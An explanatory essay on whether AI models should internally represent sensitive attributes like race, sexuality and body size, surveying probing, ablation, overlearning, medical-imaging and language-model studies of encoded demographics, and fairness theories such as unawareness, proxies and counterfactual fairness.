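# Should AI models internally represent sensitive and stigmatised attributes?

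## What it means for a model to represent a sensitive attribute

Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are large neural networks that companies train on broad collections of text or images and then put to many uses. While a model processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can often read personal characteristics from them, such as a person's ethnicity, sexuality or body size. Usually nobody deliberately trained the model to record these characteristics. Some researchers want to remove this information, some want to keep it and watch how the model uses it, and some think that only the model's outputs matter.

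For a hiring experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used anonymised résumés that had no name and did not mention race. Under "Affiliations", they listed active membership of the Morehouse College Alumni Tech Network. Morehouse, in Atlanta, is a historically Black college, so a reader who knows this will guess that the applicant is probably Black, and a language model can make the same inference. The college is a proxy, a feature that is not the attribute itself but allows someone to guess it. The guess is uncertain, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region and academic focus.

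### How a model holds the information

A language model first cuts the résumé into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long, and updates the list layer by layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, describes this list as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its own result to. By the later layers, the activations at "Morehouse" can therefore carry associations from the training data and context from the rest of the résumé, as well as the word itself. A representation is the pattern of activations that carries such information about the input.

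An embedding is a list of numbers for a whole text or image, which other programs can store and reuse. One common method, used in the tests in Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer's *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, averages the lists that the model's final layer produces for each token. If a recruitment site kept an embedding of every résumé to use in searches years later, it would also keep any information the embeddings held about applicants' race.

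A list of numbers can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Single entries seldom have one clear meaning. Barez and colleagues report that an individual neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Combinations of entries are often easier to interpret, and models sometimes encode a concept as a direction in the space, so that points further along it express more of the concept. The standard way to find a direction is to collect activations for two groups of inputs, such as résumés with typically Black names and résumés with typically White names, and subtract one group's average from the other's.

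A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute from a model's representations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation and compares it with a threshold. Probes need labelled examples, but sparse autoencoders don't. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few components drawn from a very large set. Researchers call these components features and name each one by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to text about historically Black colleges. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that such a decomposition is not unique, and that autoencoders from separate training runs can produce different individual features. Even a feature that is easy to name therefore depends partly on the autoencoder used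 to find it.

Researchers can also change activations while the model runs. As a simplified example, suppose an activation has only two entries, $v = (5, 10)$, and the race direction, scaled to length one, is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The activation's position along the direction is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$. Ablation subtracts the activation's component along the direction, $11u$, leaving $v - 11u = (-1.6, 1.2)$, which has position 0 along $u$. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen amount of the direction. For example, adding $2u$ to $v$ gives $(6.2, 11.6)$ and moves the position from 11 to 13.

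Zero is not always a neutral value. If résumés from the two groups averaged 7 and 11 along the direction, a résumé at zero would resemble neither group, so the midpoint, 9, would be a more sensible value. Karvonen and Marks moved activations to the midpoint for this kind of reason, after plain ablation had badly damaged some of their models.

### Recoverable, encoded, used and stated

"The model represents the applicant's race" can mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

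| Claim | What it means for the Morehouse résumé | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | A probe can predict the applicant's probable race from the representation | Train a probe on labelled examples and score it on new ones |
| Encoded | One organised pattern responds to Morehouse, to names and to explicit mentions of race | Find the pattern with one kind of cue, then test it on another |
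| Used | The hiring decision would change if the résumé pointed to a White applicant | Change the cue or the internal pattern and compare decisions |
| Stated | The model's answer mentions the applicant's race or gives it as a reason | Read the answer and any written reasoning |

Recoverability is the easiest to show and to overinterpret. If a representation only preserves the word "Morehouse", a flexible enough probe can still learn from its own training labels that Morehouse goes with Black applicants. That association may then exist only in the probe and not in the model. Belinkov (2021) notes this worry about complex probes in *Probing Classifiers*, the standard review of the method, and it is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes.

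Testing whether a direction works across different cues is a better check that the model itself has organised the information. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and a race direction that responded only to first names would hardly meet that definition. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from a separate set of synthetic examples in which names signalled race, yet editing those directions also reduced the bias produced by college affiliations. This suggests that the model does not keep the two kinds of cue entirely separate.

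Terminology varies, and *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) uses "encoding" to mean only that information is present, whether or not any probe can extract it. In its example, a representation holds only the square of a number. The square fixes the number's size but loses its sign, so the representation contains information about the number, but no probe can recover the number itself. The paper also lists three reasons a probe might fail: the representation lacks the information, the probe is too weak, or the sample is too small to show the effect. A poor probe score alone isn't enough to tell which of these is the cause.

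The gap between encoding and use matters most for the dispute about removal. Su and Zhang prove that this gap exists with a simple construction. Applied to the résumé case, the representation consists of two unrelated numbers, one tracking race and the other tracking experience, and the decision depends only on experience. A probe can then read race perfectly, even though changing race never changes the decision.

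Real systems behave this way too. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their training task did not require. They draw a parallel with human vision, where scientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. They also cite 2021 experiments by Elazar and colleagues, in which a probe's accuracy in detecting a property did not reliably track how much that property mattered to the model's behaviour.

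Showing that a model uses an attribute requires an intervention. An auditor can replace Morehouse with Emory, a predominantly White university also in Atlanta, and leave the rest of the résumé unchanged. If the decision changes, the college affected it, though perhaps because of prestige. The auditor can then ablate a race direction in the model. If the gap between the two résumés closes, race is the likelier cause.

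An intervention that changes a model's decision is good evidence that the model uses the attribute, but one that changes nothing is only weak evidence that it doesn't. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that the encoding a probe finds may not be the one the model relies on, in which case ablating it would leave a biased decision unchanged. Hu and colleagues also describe how, when researchers switch off some of a model's components, later ones can partly compensate.

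If a decision depends on the input only through a given representation, it cannot use information that the representation lacks, because later computation cannot restore lost information. Any information the decision uses must therefore be recoverable from the representation, at least in principle, though information can be recoverable without being used.

What a model says can differ from what it represents and from what affects its decisions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) recounts work on probes showing that a model's internal activations contain a good deal of information that its next-word predictions do not reveal. In the hiring experiment, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even where those cues had shifted the decisions. A model could also mention that Morehouse is a historically Black college and still decide on programming experience alone. If an auditor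 asks a model for the applicant's race and it refuses to answer, the auditor has learned very little about its representations or its hiring decisions.

### Sensitive and stigmatised attributes

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as ethnicity or sexuality, whose use or disclosure can harm the person. A stigmatised attribute is one that a society devalues, whether or not the law protects it. In *The Conceptualizations, Causes, and Consequences of Stigma*, Pachankis and Wang explain that the sociological definition also requires that people with the trait be stereotyped, labelled and separated from others, and that they have less access to power and resources than people without it.

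Stigma reaches well past the familiar categories of discrimination law. Pachankis, Hatzenbuehler and colleagues (2018), in *The Burden of Stigma on Health and Well-Being*, classified 93 stigmas with the help of experts and members of the public. The list includes being Black, being lesbian, gay or bisexual, and being fat, but also old age, autism, HIV, poverty and a criminal record. The raters scored each stigma on six dimensions:

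- concealability, or how visible it is to others
- course, or how long it lasts
- disruptiveness, or how far it interferes with social interaction
- aesthetics, or how likely it is to provoke disgust
- origin, or how far people think its onset was under the person's control
- peril, or how dangerous or contagious it seems

Research on AI bias has mostly covered far fewer attributes than the 93 stigmas. In *SocialStigmaQA*, Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues (2023) observed that existing datasets concentrated on protected features such as race and gender, and they turned the 93 stigmas into about 10,000 test questions about everyday situations. Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, put those questions to three small open language models. They counted 11% of answers as biased for the cluster that includes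 old age and Asian American identity, and 60% for the cluster that people see as threatening, which includes criminal records. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since a criminal record is relevant to some jobs and ethnicity is relevant to hardly any. Even so, an audit confined to race and gender would have missed most of the biased answers these models gave.

Ethnicity, sexuality and body size are all on the list, but they pose different problems, most obviously because they differ in visibility. People usually notice body size and often infer ethnicity on sight, whereas sexuality is easier to conceal. However, the raters were judging ordinary social encounters, and a model reading text has different evidence. A résumé without a photograph gives almost no evidence of weight, but a line about volunteering for a gay rights group can indicate the applicant's sexuality, which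 an interviewer would not have seen.

Legal protection is uneven as well. US federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race and, since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, by sexual orientation. No federal statute explicitly prohibits weight discrimination, although Michigan's civil rights law does. People also tend to regard obesity as controllable, and Pachankis and Wang report that stigmas seen as controllable draw hostility, while those seen as uncontrollable draw pity.

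Training a probe or comparing the averages of two groups requires labels, and these can be makeshift. Among the datasets that Schröder and colleagues used, one inferred gender from pronouns and another used African American English as its label. In the hate speech datasets, paid annotators marked the groups that a comment mentioned or attacked. These annotations describe the topic of a text and do not identify the writer as gay or Black, so a probe trained on them may detect talk about a group without detecting membership of it. Body size is even harder to label, because ordinary prose has no marker for it comparable to the pronouns that indicate gender.

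### Three proposals

The most direct proposal is to remove the representation, so that nobody can read the attribute from the model. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with instructing a model not to use demographic information, which has to work in every new prompt and setting. Removal is attractive mainly because it is reliable, since a decision cannot draw on information that is gone. Deleting the applicant's name leaves the Morehouse line in place, but successful removal inside the model would deal with both clues to race. Removal need not mean deleting every idea connected with race, and Karvonen and Marks sought only to neutralise its influence on decisions.

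Other researchers would keep the representation and monitor its use, mainly because a model may need to represent a group to recognise prejudice against it. Schröder and colleagues, who describe removal as a common approach, add that sensitivity to marginalised groups might produce fairer and generally better results. They give the example of dialect, which reveals something about the writer's identity but also helps a model understand what the writer means. Keeping the representation would also let an overseer inspect it when race affects a hiring decision but the written reasoning doesn't mention race. However, the overseer would need a way to detect whether the model uses the attribute, because a probe alone shows only that the attribute can be recovered from the representation.

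The remaining proposal is to keep the representation and regulate only outputs. Rejection harms an applicant whatever the model's activations were, and outsiders can test for unequal treatment by submitting pairs of résumés, without access to the model's internals. Barez and colleagues rate such behavioural tests as fast and practical at scale, though not designed to reveal how a model reached its answer. A regulator of outputs can accept that limitation, provided that the Morehouse graduate and an equally qualified Emory graduate have the same chance of an interview.

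## Evidence that models learn these attributes without being asked

A network trained for a narrow task often learns information about people that the task does not require. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) named this overlearning. In the paper's clearest case, Song and Shmatikov trained a small network to classify photographs of faces as male or female. Race was almost uncorrelated with gender in the photographs, so information about race was of little use for the task. A probe on the network's last hidden layer still predicted race correctly 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race.

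They then trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, and the probe still scored between 61% and 62%, whichever race the network had seen. These networks can't have learned race as a category, because all the faces in their training data were of the same race. More likely, they learned to measure shapes and shades that help to tell men from women, and those measurements also differ between racial groups. Removing racial labels from the training data, or even removing all races but one, would not have kept information about race out of the networks.

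An experiment on text gave similar results. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to predict Twitter users' ages from single tweets. A probe on that network could pick a tweet's author out of 151 users 38% of the time, while always guessing the same user would be right at most 7% of the time. All of these scores are well above guessing, though none is high enough to rely on for an individual.

### Race in medical images

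Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

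Those networks were trained to predict race, so their scores show only that the images contain the information. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, tested overlearning more directly. The researchers trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its final layer with a new one trained to predict race. The modified network reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. A network originally trained to recognise individual patients reached 0.83.

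Foundation models also learn these attributes without being asked. CheXzero was trained on chest X-rays and their clinical reports, without demographic labels. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on its frozen features and tested it on 480 chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.92 for identifying female patients, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists who judged the same images did fairly well on sex but barely beat chance on race.

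Researchers are still uncertain how the networks predict race. Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations and found that body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65. Their networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that a person could see no anatomy in them.

Heart imaging studies suggest more ordinary explanations, at least for some kinds of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), researchers trained networks on ultrasound videos. Predictions of age and sex carried over to other hospitals, but predictions of race did not, and the race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in artificial intelligence–based cine* (2025) describes networks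 that predicted race from cardiac MRI mainly from fat under the skin and image artefacts. Their accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the images.

A probe labelled "race" may therefore be detecting body fat or a flaw in the scan. Such a proxy can still produce the same unequal treatment as race itself. It also makes removal harder, because an engineer would have to decide which correlates to remove, and some, such as body fat, may matter medically.

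### Ethnicity in language models

Language models can infer a lot about a person from their writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for eight personal attributes, including location, income and sex. A comment about waiting for a hook turn, for instance, suggests that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. The models had no special training for this task, but the best one's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

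Staab and colleagues examined only the models' answers. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for ethnicity in the activations of three open models that are small by current standards (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). They used machine-written toxic statements about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people from the ToxiGen dataset, and sentences from real clinical notes from the C-REACT dataset. Some of the clinical sentences name the patient's race, while others only imply it, for example by recording that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter.

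The researchers averaged each model's final-layer activations over a text and trained linear probes to predict the group. The probes picked the correct group out of four for 75% to 78% of the ToxiGen statements. On the clinical notes, which had three groups, their accuracy was 90% to 94% for sentences that mentioned race explicitly and 76% to 82% for sentences that contained only a proxy. Uneven group sizes probably exaggerate that difference. Macro-F1, which weights every group equally, ranged from 0.70 to 0.85 for explicit mentions and from 0.74 to 0.80 for proxies.

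Hu, Li and Gao interpreted the directions that the probes had found using the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next word. The highest-scoring words serve as a rough translation of the direction. Most of the directions produced sensible words, such as "Asian" and "Chinese" for the Asian group. But the direction for Black people in Qwen produced programming terms and unrelated foreign words, even though Qwen's probe was about as accurate overall as the others. Either the translation failed or the probe was separating the statements by some other pattern.

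The same method produced clearer results for single neurons. One neuron in Qwen had "black" among its top words in both English and Chinese. Other neurons had top words that linked Black people with slavery and segregation, or Native Americans with colonisation. These lists look neat partly because the researchers kept only neurons whose top words clearly matched the group. The match was less consistent when they measured which texts activated the neurons. The Latino neurons in Qwen and Llama responded strongly to statements about Latinos, while the neurons for Asian and Native American people had weak or inconsistent responses.

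The models' representations of explicit labels and proxies also overlapped only partly. The probe direction for White patients, when trained on proxies, translated into words such as "Russian" and "Moscow" in all three models, because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in those notes. The direction reflected what distinguished White patients in this dataset and is not a general representation of whiteness.

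A model can also hold information that its answers don't reflect. Hu, Li and Gao asked each model to choose a patient's race based on sentences that contained only proxies for race. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, although a probe on its activations had predicted race from such sentences with 80% accuracy. Mistral made only 21 errors, mostly by classifying White patients as Black. Reversing the influence of selected neurons changed many of the wrong answers, so the models use at least part of the information the researchers found.

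### Gender in ambiguous images

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) mainly study the gap between models' activations and their answers. They tested four open models that take both images and text, using pictures of people at work who were faceless or obscured so that their gender could not be seen. An image generator produced 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, and a person discarded any with visible signs of gender.

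When the researchers asked for a description, three of the four models almost always wrote "the person". When the researchers insisted on a guess, the models mostly answered "male". They did so for 88% to 97% of hairdressers and 72% to 97% of babysitters, although more than nine in ten American workers in each occupation are women. Makeup artists were the only group that all four models mostly guessed to be female.

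To test whether the activations leaned the same way, the researchers devised a score that needs no labelled images. They converted the activation at each patch of the image into the space where the model represents words. They found the 20 nearest entries in a list of male and female terms, such as "father" and "mother", and scored the mix from −1 (all male) to +1 (all female). The image's score was the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest leaning.

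For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply towards the output, sometimes becoming male. Male leanings persisted to the output. A version of one model without instruction training showed a weaker form of the same pattern, so safety training probably didn't create it. The pattern also depended on images. When the researchers supplied only the name of a female-dominated occupation, the female signal grew in the late layers.

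The score measures how close lists of numbers are to each other, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how much it depends on the conversion into word space. Their best evidence comes from an experiment on 20 images per occupation, in which removing a gender direction from one middle layer cut the share of "female" guesses from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. The gender signal therefore affected the answers, even where a later stage of processing usually weakened it.

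However, these pictures contained no gender for the models to detect, so the female signal for a faceless florist can only reflect an association with the scene. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score. In this experiment, the models represented a gender stereotype.

### Sexuality, or a stereotype of it

The same distinction underlies a long dispute about faces and sexual orientation. In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a classifier could tell gay people from straight people by their photographs. They used a network built to recognise individual faces to extract features from about 35,000 pictures on an American dating website, then fitted a simple linear classifier to the users' stated preferences. This classifier would now be called a probe, and the underlying network had never been trained to predict sexual orientation. Given one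 picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 71% for women. Wang and Kosinski suggested that prenatal hormones might influence both facial structure and orientation.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that grooming and photographic style could explain the result. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight respondents differed in how often they wore makeup, glasses or facial hair. A few yes-or-no questions about such habits predicted sexual orientation nearly as well as the classifier did. They also noted that the angle of a selfie changes the apparent shape of the face, so even differences in measured jaw shape may come from how people hold their phones.

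If they are right, the classifier did predict how people described themselves, but through proxies. This suggests two checks for such findings. A pattern that doesn't match people's own reports is only a stereotype. One that matches them but disappears once researchers hold grooming and camera angle constant is a proxy, and it may be accurate for hardly anyone beyond the users of one dating site. Only a pattern that passes both checks in several populations would be good evidence that the model had learned something closer to the attribute.

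A real correlation can be nearly useless for judging an individual. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 81% of gay men and 81% of straight men, and 5% of men are gay. Among 1,000 men, it would correctly label about 41 as gay and wrongly label about 181 as gay, so fewer than one in five of the men it labelled gay would be gay.

Image generators provide evidence only about the stereotype. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two commercial models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI, to edit 1,002 synthetic faces so that each person looked Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and gay or straight. The prompt ruled out flags, symbols and extra people. Google's model almost never refused. OpenAI's refused 17% to 30% of requests, depending on the source of the faces, and refused more often when the request included "gay".

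The researchers then trained separate classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% to 53% for separating two random halves of the same category. For Hispanic and White faces, accuracy reached 99.8%. Hair mattered much more in separating the female-presenting faces than the male-presenting ones, which fits an old stereotype about lesbians and short hair.

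The faces were synthetic and had no real sexual orientation, so the models can only have drawn on an idea of what gay people look like. That idea also appeared in text. Datta and colleagues gave the altered pictures back to the models without saying how they had been altered, and asked for a character sketch. The models more often described the "gay" versions as working in fashion or theatre and the "straight" versions as playing soccer.

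Both models nearly always declined to say whether a person in a photograph was gay, but both would draw the stereotype when asked. The experiment doesn't show where the models represent that stereotype, because the researchers analysed finished images and had no access to activations.

### Body size

Researchers have studied body size much less, and the best recent evidence is about how models judge people rather than what their activations contain. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) generated 500 synthetic portraits that varied in age, gender, ethnicity and body type (thin, normal or obese). It showed them to six open models and asked for 25 either-or judgements, such as competent or incompetent, honest or fraudulent, and wealthy or poor. It asked each question in several orderings so that a preference for the first option would not distort the results.

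On average across the models, body type made a statistically significant difference in 76% of the judgements, compared with 78% for age, 67% for ethnicity and 51% for gender. Models tended to judge obese and elderly people less favourably on traits related to both warmth and competence. A significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance but may still be small, so Kolli and colleagues also measured how far the groups' shares of favourable answers spread around the average. This measure runs from 0 to 0.5.

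| Model | Judgements affected by body type | Judgements affected by ethnicity | Spread by body type | Spread by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 80% | 84% | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-4 | 56% | 72% | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| InternVL3 | 68% | 76% | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 96% | 44% | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| Pixtral | 100% | 84% | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3 | 56% | 44% | 0.046 | 0.026 |

LLaVA accounts for much of the difference between the averages, and in three of the six models ethnicity affected more judgements than body type did. The spread, however, was larger for body type in all six.

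The body-type comparison has an important weakness because it used different faces, and the image generator may have changed other things along with weight. Elsewhere, the study used images in which only one feature, such as glasses or a hairstyle, had been edited.

These results are evidence that the models used body size, or something correlated with it in the pictures, so the activations must have carried that information. But Kolli and colleagues did not look for it there, and they say their study does not explain the mechanisms. An engineer who wanted to remove the representation would therefore know that one probably exists, but not which layer or direction holds it.

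### What probes cannot show

Probing has the opposite weakness, since it can locate information without showing how the model uses it. Even the location is uncertain if the probe has learned the task itself, a worry Belinkov raised about complex probes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same probe to predict it. A probe that does well on these meaningless labels has enough capacity to memorise them. By this standard, the single new layer in *Reading Race* is stronger evidence than the two-layer network that Song and Shmatikov used as a probe, because it had less capacity to learn the task itself.

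A probe is also limited to the categories labelled in its training data. The medical studies mostly used self-reported race in a few broad categories, and Gichoya and colleagues stress that race is a social and legal construct, which people often confuse with ancestry. Hu, Li and Gao merged ToxiGen's Chinese category with its Asian one, and its Mexican category with its Latino one. ToxiGen's labels, like those of the hate speech datasets that Schröder and colleagues used, record what a statement is about, not who wrote it. Researchers could not use any of these datasets to test whether a model distinguishes, for example, Haitian from Nigerian patients, although the proxy words that Hu, Li and Gao recovered suggest that it might.

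The hardest problem is telling whether a model uses the attributes it encodes. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it was still unclear how to establish this. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) sets out one approach, which is to measure whether unfairness rises and falls with the strength of the encoding.

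Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used a more direct method on 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. They trained linear classifiers to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia, from the embeddings of six models. They then subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear formula could predict from a patient attribute, retrained the classifiers, and measured how much accuracy fell.

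How easily an attribute could be read was a poor guide to how much the classifiers depended on it. Sex was the easiest of the 24 attributes to read, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Race had an average AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read than either, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The classifiers depended most on attributes with a strong statistical link to the findings.

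Diagnostic accuracy still differed between racial groups, by an average of 0.069 in AUC. The gap varied with how common each finding was in each group, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow it. This counts against a plausible explanation from Yang and colleagues, who had found that CheXzero missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients than in others, with wider gaps than radiologists showed. They proposed that the model's strong encoding of demographics could be the reason. Kim and colleagues included CheXzero in part of their analysis and again found that race contributed little.

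Their removal test is better evidence than a probe score of whether a model uses an attribute, but it covers only new linear classifiers built on the embeddings, whereas Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero's own diagnoses. The test also removed only linear traces of the attributes, so a small neural network could still predict sex from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. When Kim and colleagues tried a nonlinear removal method on five of the attributes, sex and race again mattered least, though their effect was not quite zero.

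A failed probe also does not prove that an attribute is absent. In *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), a comparison of several detection methods, probes recovered sex from most of the chest X-ray embeddings but missed race in all of them. Methods that looked for clusters of patients, or for unequal performance between groups, flagged both attributes. Kim and colleagues had predicted race from the same kind of embedding with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.90, so an auditor who ran only the probes in *SHORTKIT-ML* could have certified a model as free of racial information that another team could extract.

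## Theory: is a decision fairer when the attribute is ignored?

The argument about removing attributes is older than language models and began with predictions made from tables of data. A bank predicting which borrowers will repay keeps a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as income or postcode, and it can leave out the column for race. Fairness through unawareness is the idea that a decision is fair if the attribute is not among its inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses $A$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for the other recorded facts and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction. Any rule that computes $\hat{Y}$ from $X$ alone satisfies the definition.

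The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) adapts this idea to text. A model $\mathcal{M}$ with parameters $\theta$ is unaware if deleting explicit references to the group leaves its output unchanged, or $\mathcal{M}(X;\theta) = \mathcal{M}(X_{\setminus A};\theta)$. The Morehouse résumé never mentions race, so every model passes this test on it, including one that rejects all Morehouse graduates. The survey also defines a stricter condition, invariance, which requires matching outputs for inputs that refer to different groups. An auditor who swaps Morehouse for Emory is testing something close to invariance.

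### The case for ignoring the attribute

Ignoring the attribute guarantees that two people with the same record get the same decision, so nobody loses a job because other members of their group did badly in the past. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces the wider principle, that similar people should receive similar treatment, to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency.

Ignoring the attribute also offers some protection against deliberate misuse. An employer who dislikes a group cannot directly use a column that the system doesn't have, and an outsider can confirm that the column is missing by reading the list of inputs. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists several abuses that become easier when a company knows who belongs to a group. In one, a company deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority so that it can later cite their failure as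 a reason to stop selecting people from that minority.

Privacy is a separate benefit, because a company that never records sexuality cannot leak or sell it. This matters most for stigmas that people can otherwise conceal.

The last argument for ignoring an attribute such as race is that recording it sorts everyone into a few categories and treats the category as a fact about the person, like height, although the categories differ between countries and people disagree about who belongs in them. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) mostly criticise blindness in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, but they also warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation makes group differences look rigid and legitimate.

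### Proxies

Dwork and colleagues gave the standard objection, which is that other data often repeat the information in the deleted column. They called this redundant encoding. In their example, deleting the sex and "interested in" fields from a man's Facebook profile would not hide that he is gay, because an earlier study had predicted this from the stated preferences of his male friends.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, consider a group $z$ that can be computed from the other facts $x$, so that $z = g(x)$. For any rule $f(x, z)$ that uses the group, the rule $\tilde{f}(x) = f(x, g(x))$ makes exactly the same decisions without taking the group as an input. Perfect redundancy is unlikely, as they acknowledge, but partial redundancy is common.

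This weakens the argument about misuse most, because a dishonest employer can collect facts that predict race while the list of inputs looks innocent. Individuals are still guaranteed only that identical records lead to identical decisions, which does little for people whose records differ because of their group.

Honest designers can also cause harm by leaving the attribute out. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who wants to charge aggressive drivers more. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, but so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Let $U$ be a driver's aggressiveness, which alone determines accident risk, and let $A$ be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars is $X = U + 2A$. A driver with $U = 3$ then scores 5 if they belong to the group and 3 if they don't.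 An insurer who knows only $X$ will charge the group member more. An insurer who also knows $A$ can compute $X - 2A$, which is 3 in both cases, and an ordinary regression on $X$ and $A$ makes this correction automatically. In this example, the insurer has to use race to give equally aggressive drivers equal prices.

Counterfactual fairness is the standard that Kusner and colleagues propose instead. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

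$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

Here $x$ and $a$ are the person's actual record and group, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction that the same person would have received as a member of group $a'$. The two sides must be equal for every prediction $y$ and every other group $a'$. To apply the test, an analyst first infers the background factors $U$ from what is known about the person. The analyst then changes the group from $a$ to $a'$, recalculates everything that group membership causes, and checks whether the prediction changes. For the Morehouse graduate, the analyst must work out which college, neighbourhood and first job the same person would have had as a White applicant, not just change one line of the résumé.

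Nobody can observe that other life, so the answer depends on a model of what causes what, which Kusner and colleagues call a strong assumption. Their standard can also rule out accurate predictions. If prejudiced employers keep members of a group out of work, more people in that group will default on loans, and a lender who predicted every default correctly would still fail the test. The lender might reply that it did not cause the unemployment and should not bear the cost. A better causal model would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about responsibility.

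### When the same fact means different things

The same feature can also mean different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues imagine a culture that steers its most talented students into engineering and its weaker ones into finance, while the surrounding culture does the reverse. A recruiter who ignores group membership and looks for talent among finance graduates will pick the weaker students from the first culture.

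In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) generalise from cases like this. They argue that a decision-maker who cares about equity should still make the most accurate prediction possible, using race if it helps, and then address equity in how they use the prediction, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. In their example of college admissions, including race in the prediction could improve both equity and efficiency.

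In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 job applicants, some with a gap in their careers. Applicants in group A with a gap succeed in the job 40% of the time. Everyone else, including people in B with a gap, succeeds 80% of the time. The employer accepts anyone whose estimated chance of success is at least 75%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a gap | 20 | 60 |
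| Success rate with a gap | 40% | 80% |
| Success rate without a gap | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted by the blind model | 80 | 40 |
| Accepted by the aware model | 80 | 100 |

The blind model has to give everyone with a gap the same estimate, which is $(20 \times 0.4 + 60 \times 0.8)/80 = 0.7$. It therefore rejects 60 people in B whose true success rate is 80%, and 48 of them would have done well. The aware model accepts them, and nobody in A is worse off.

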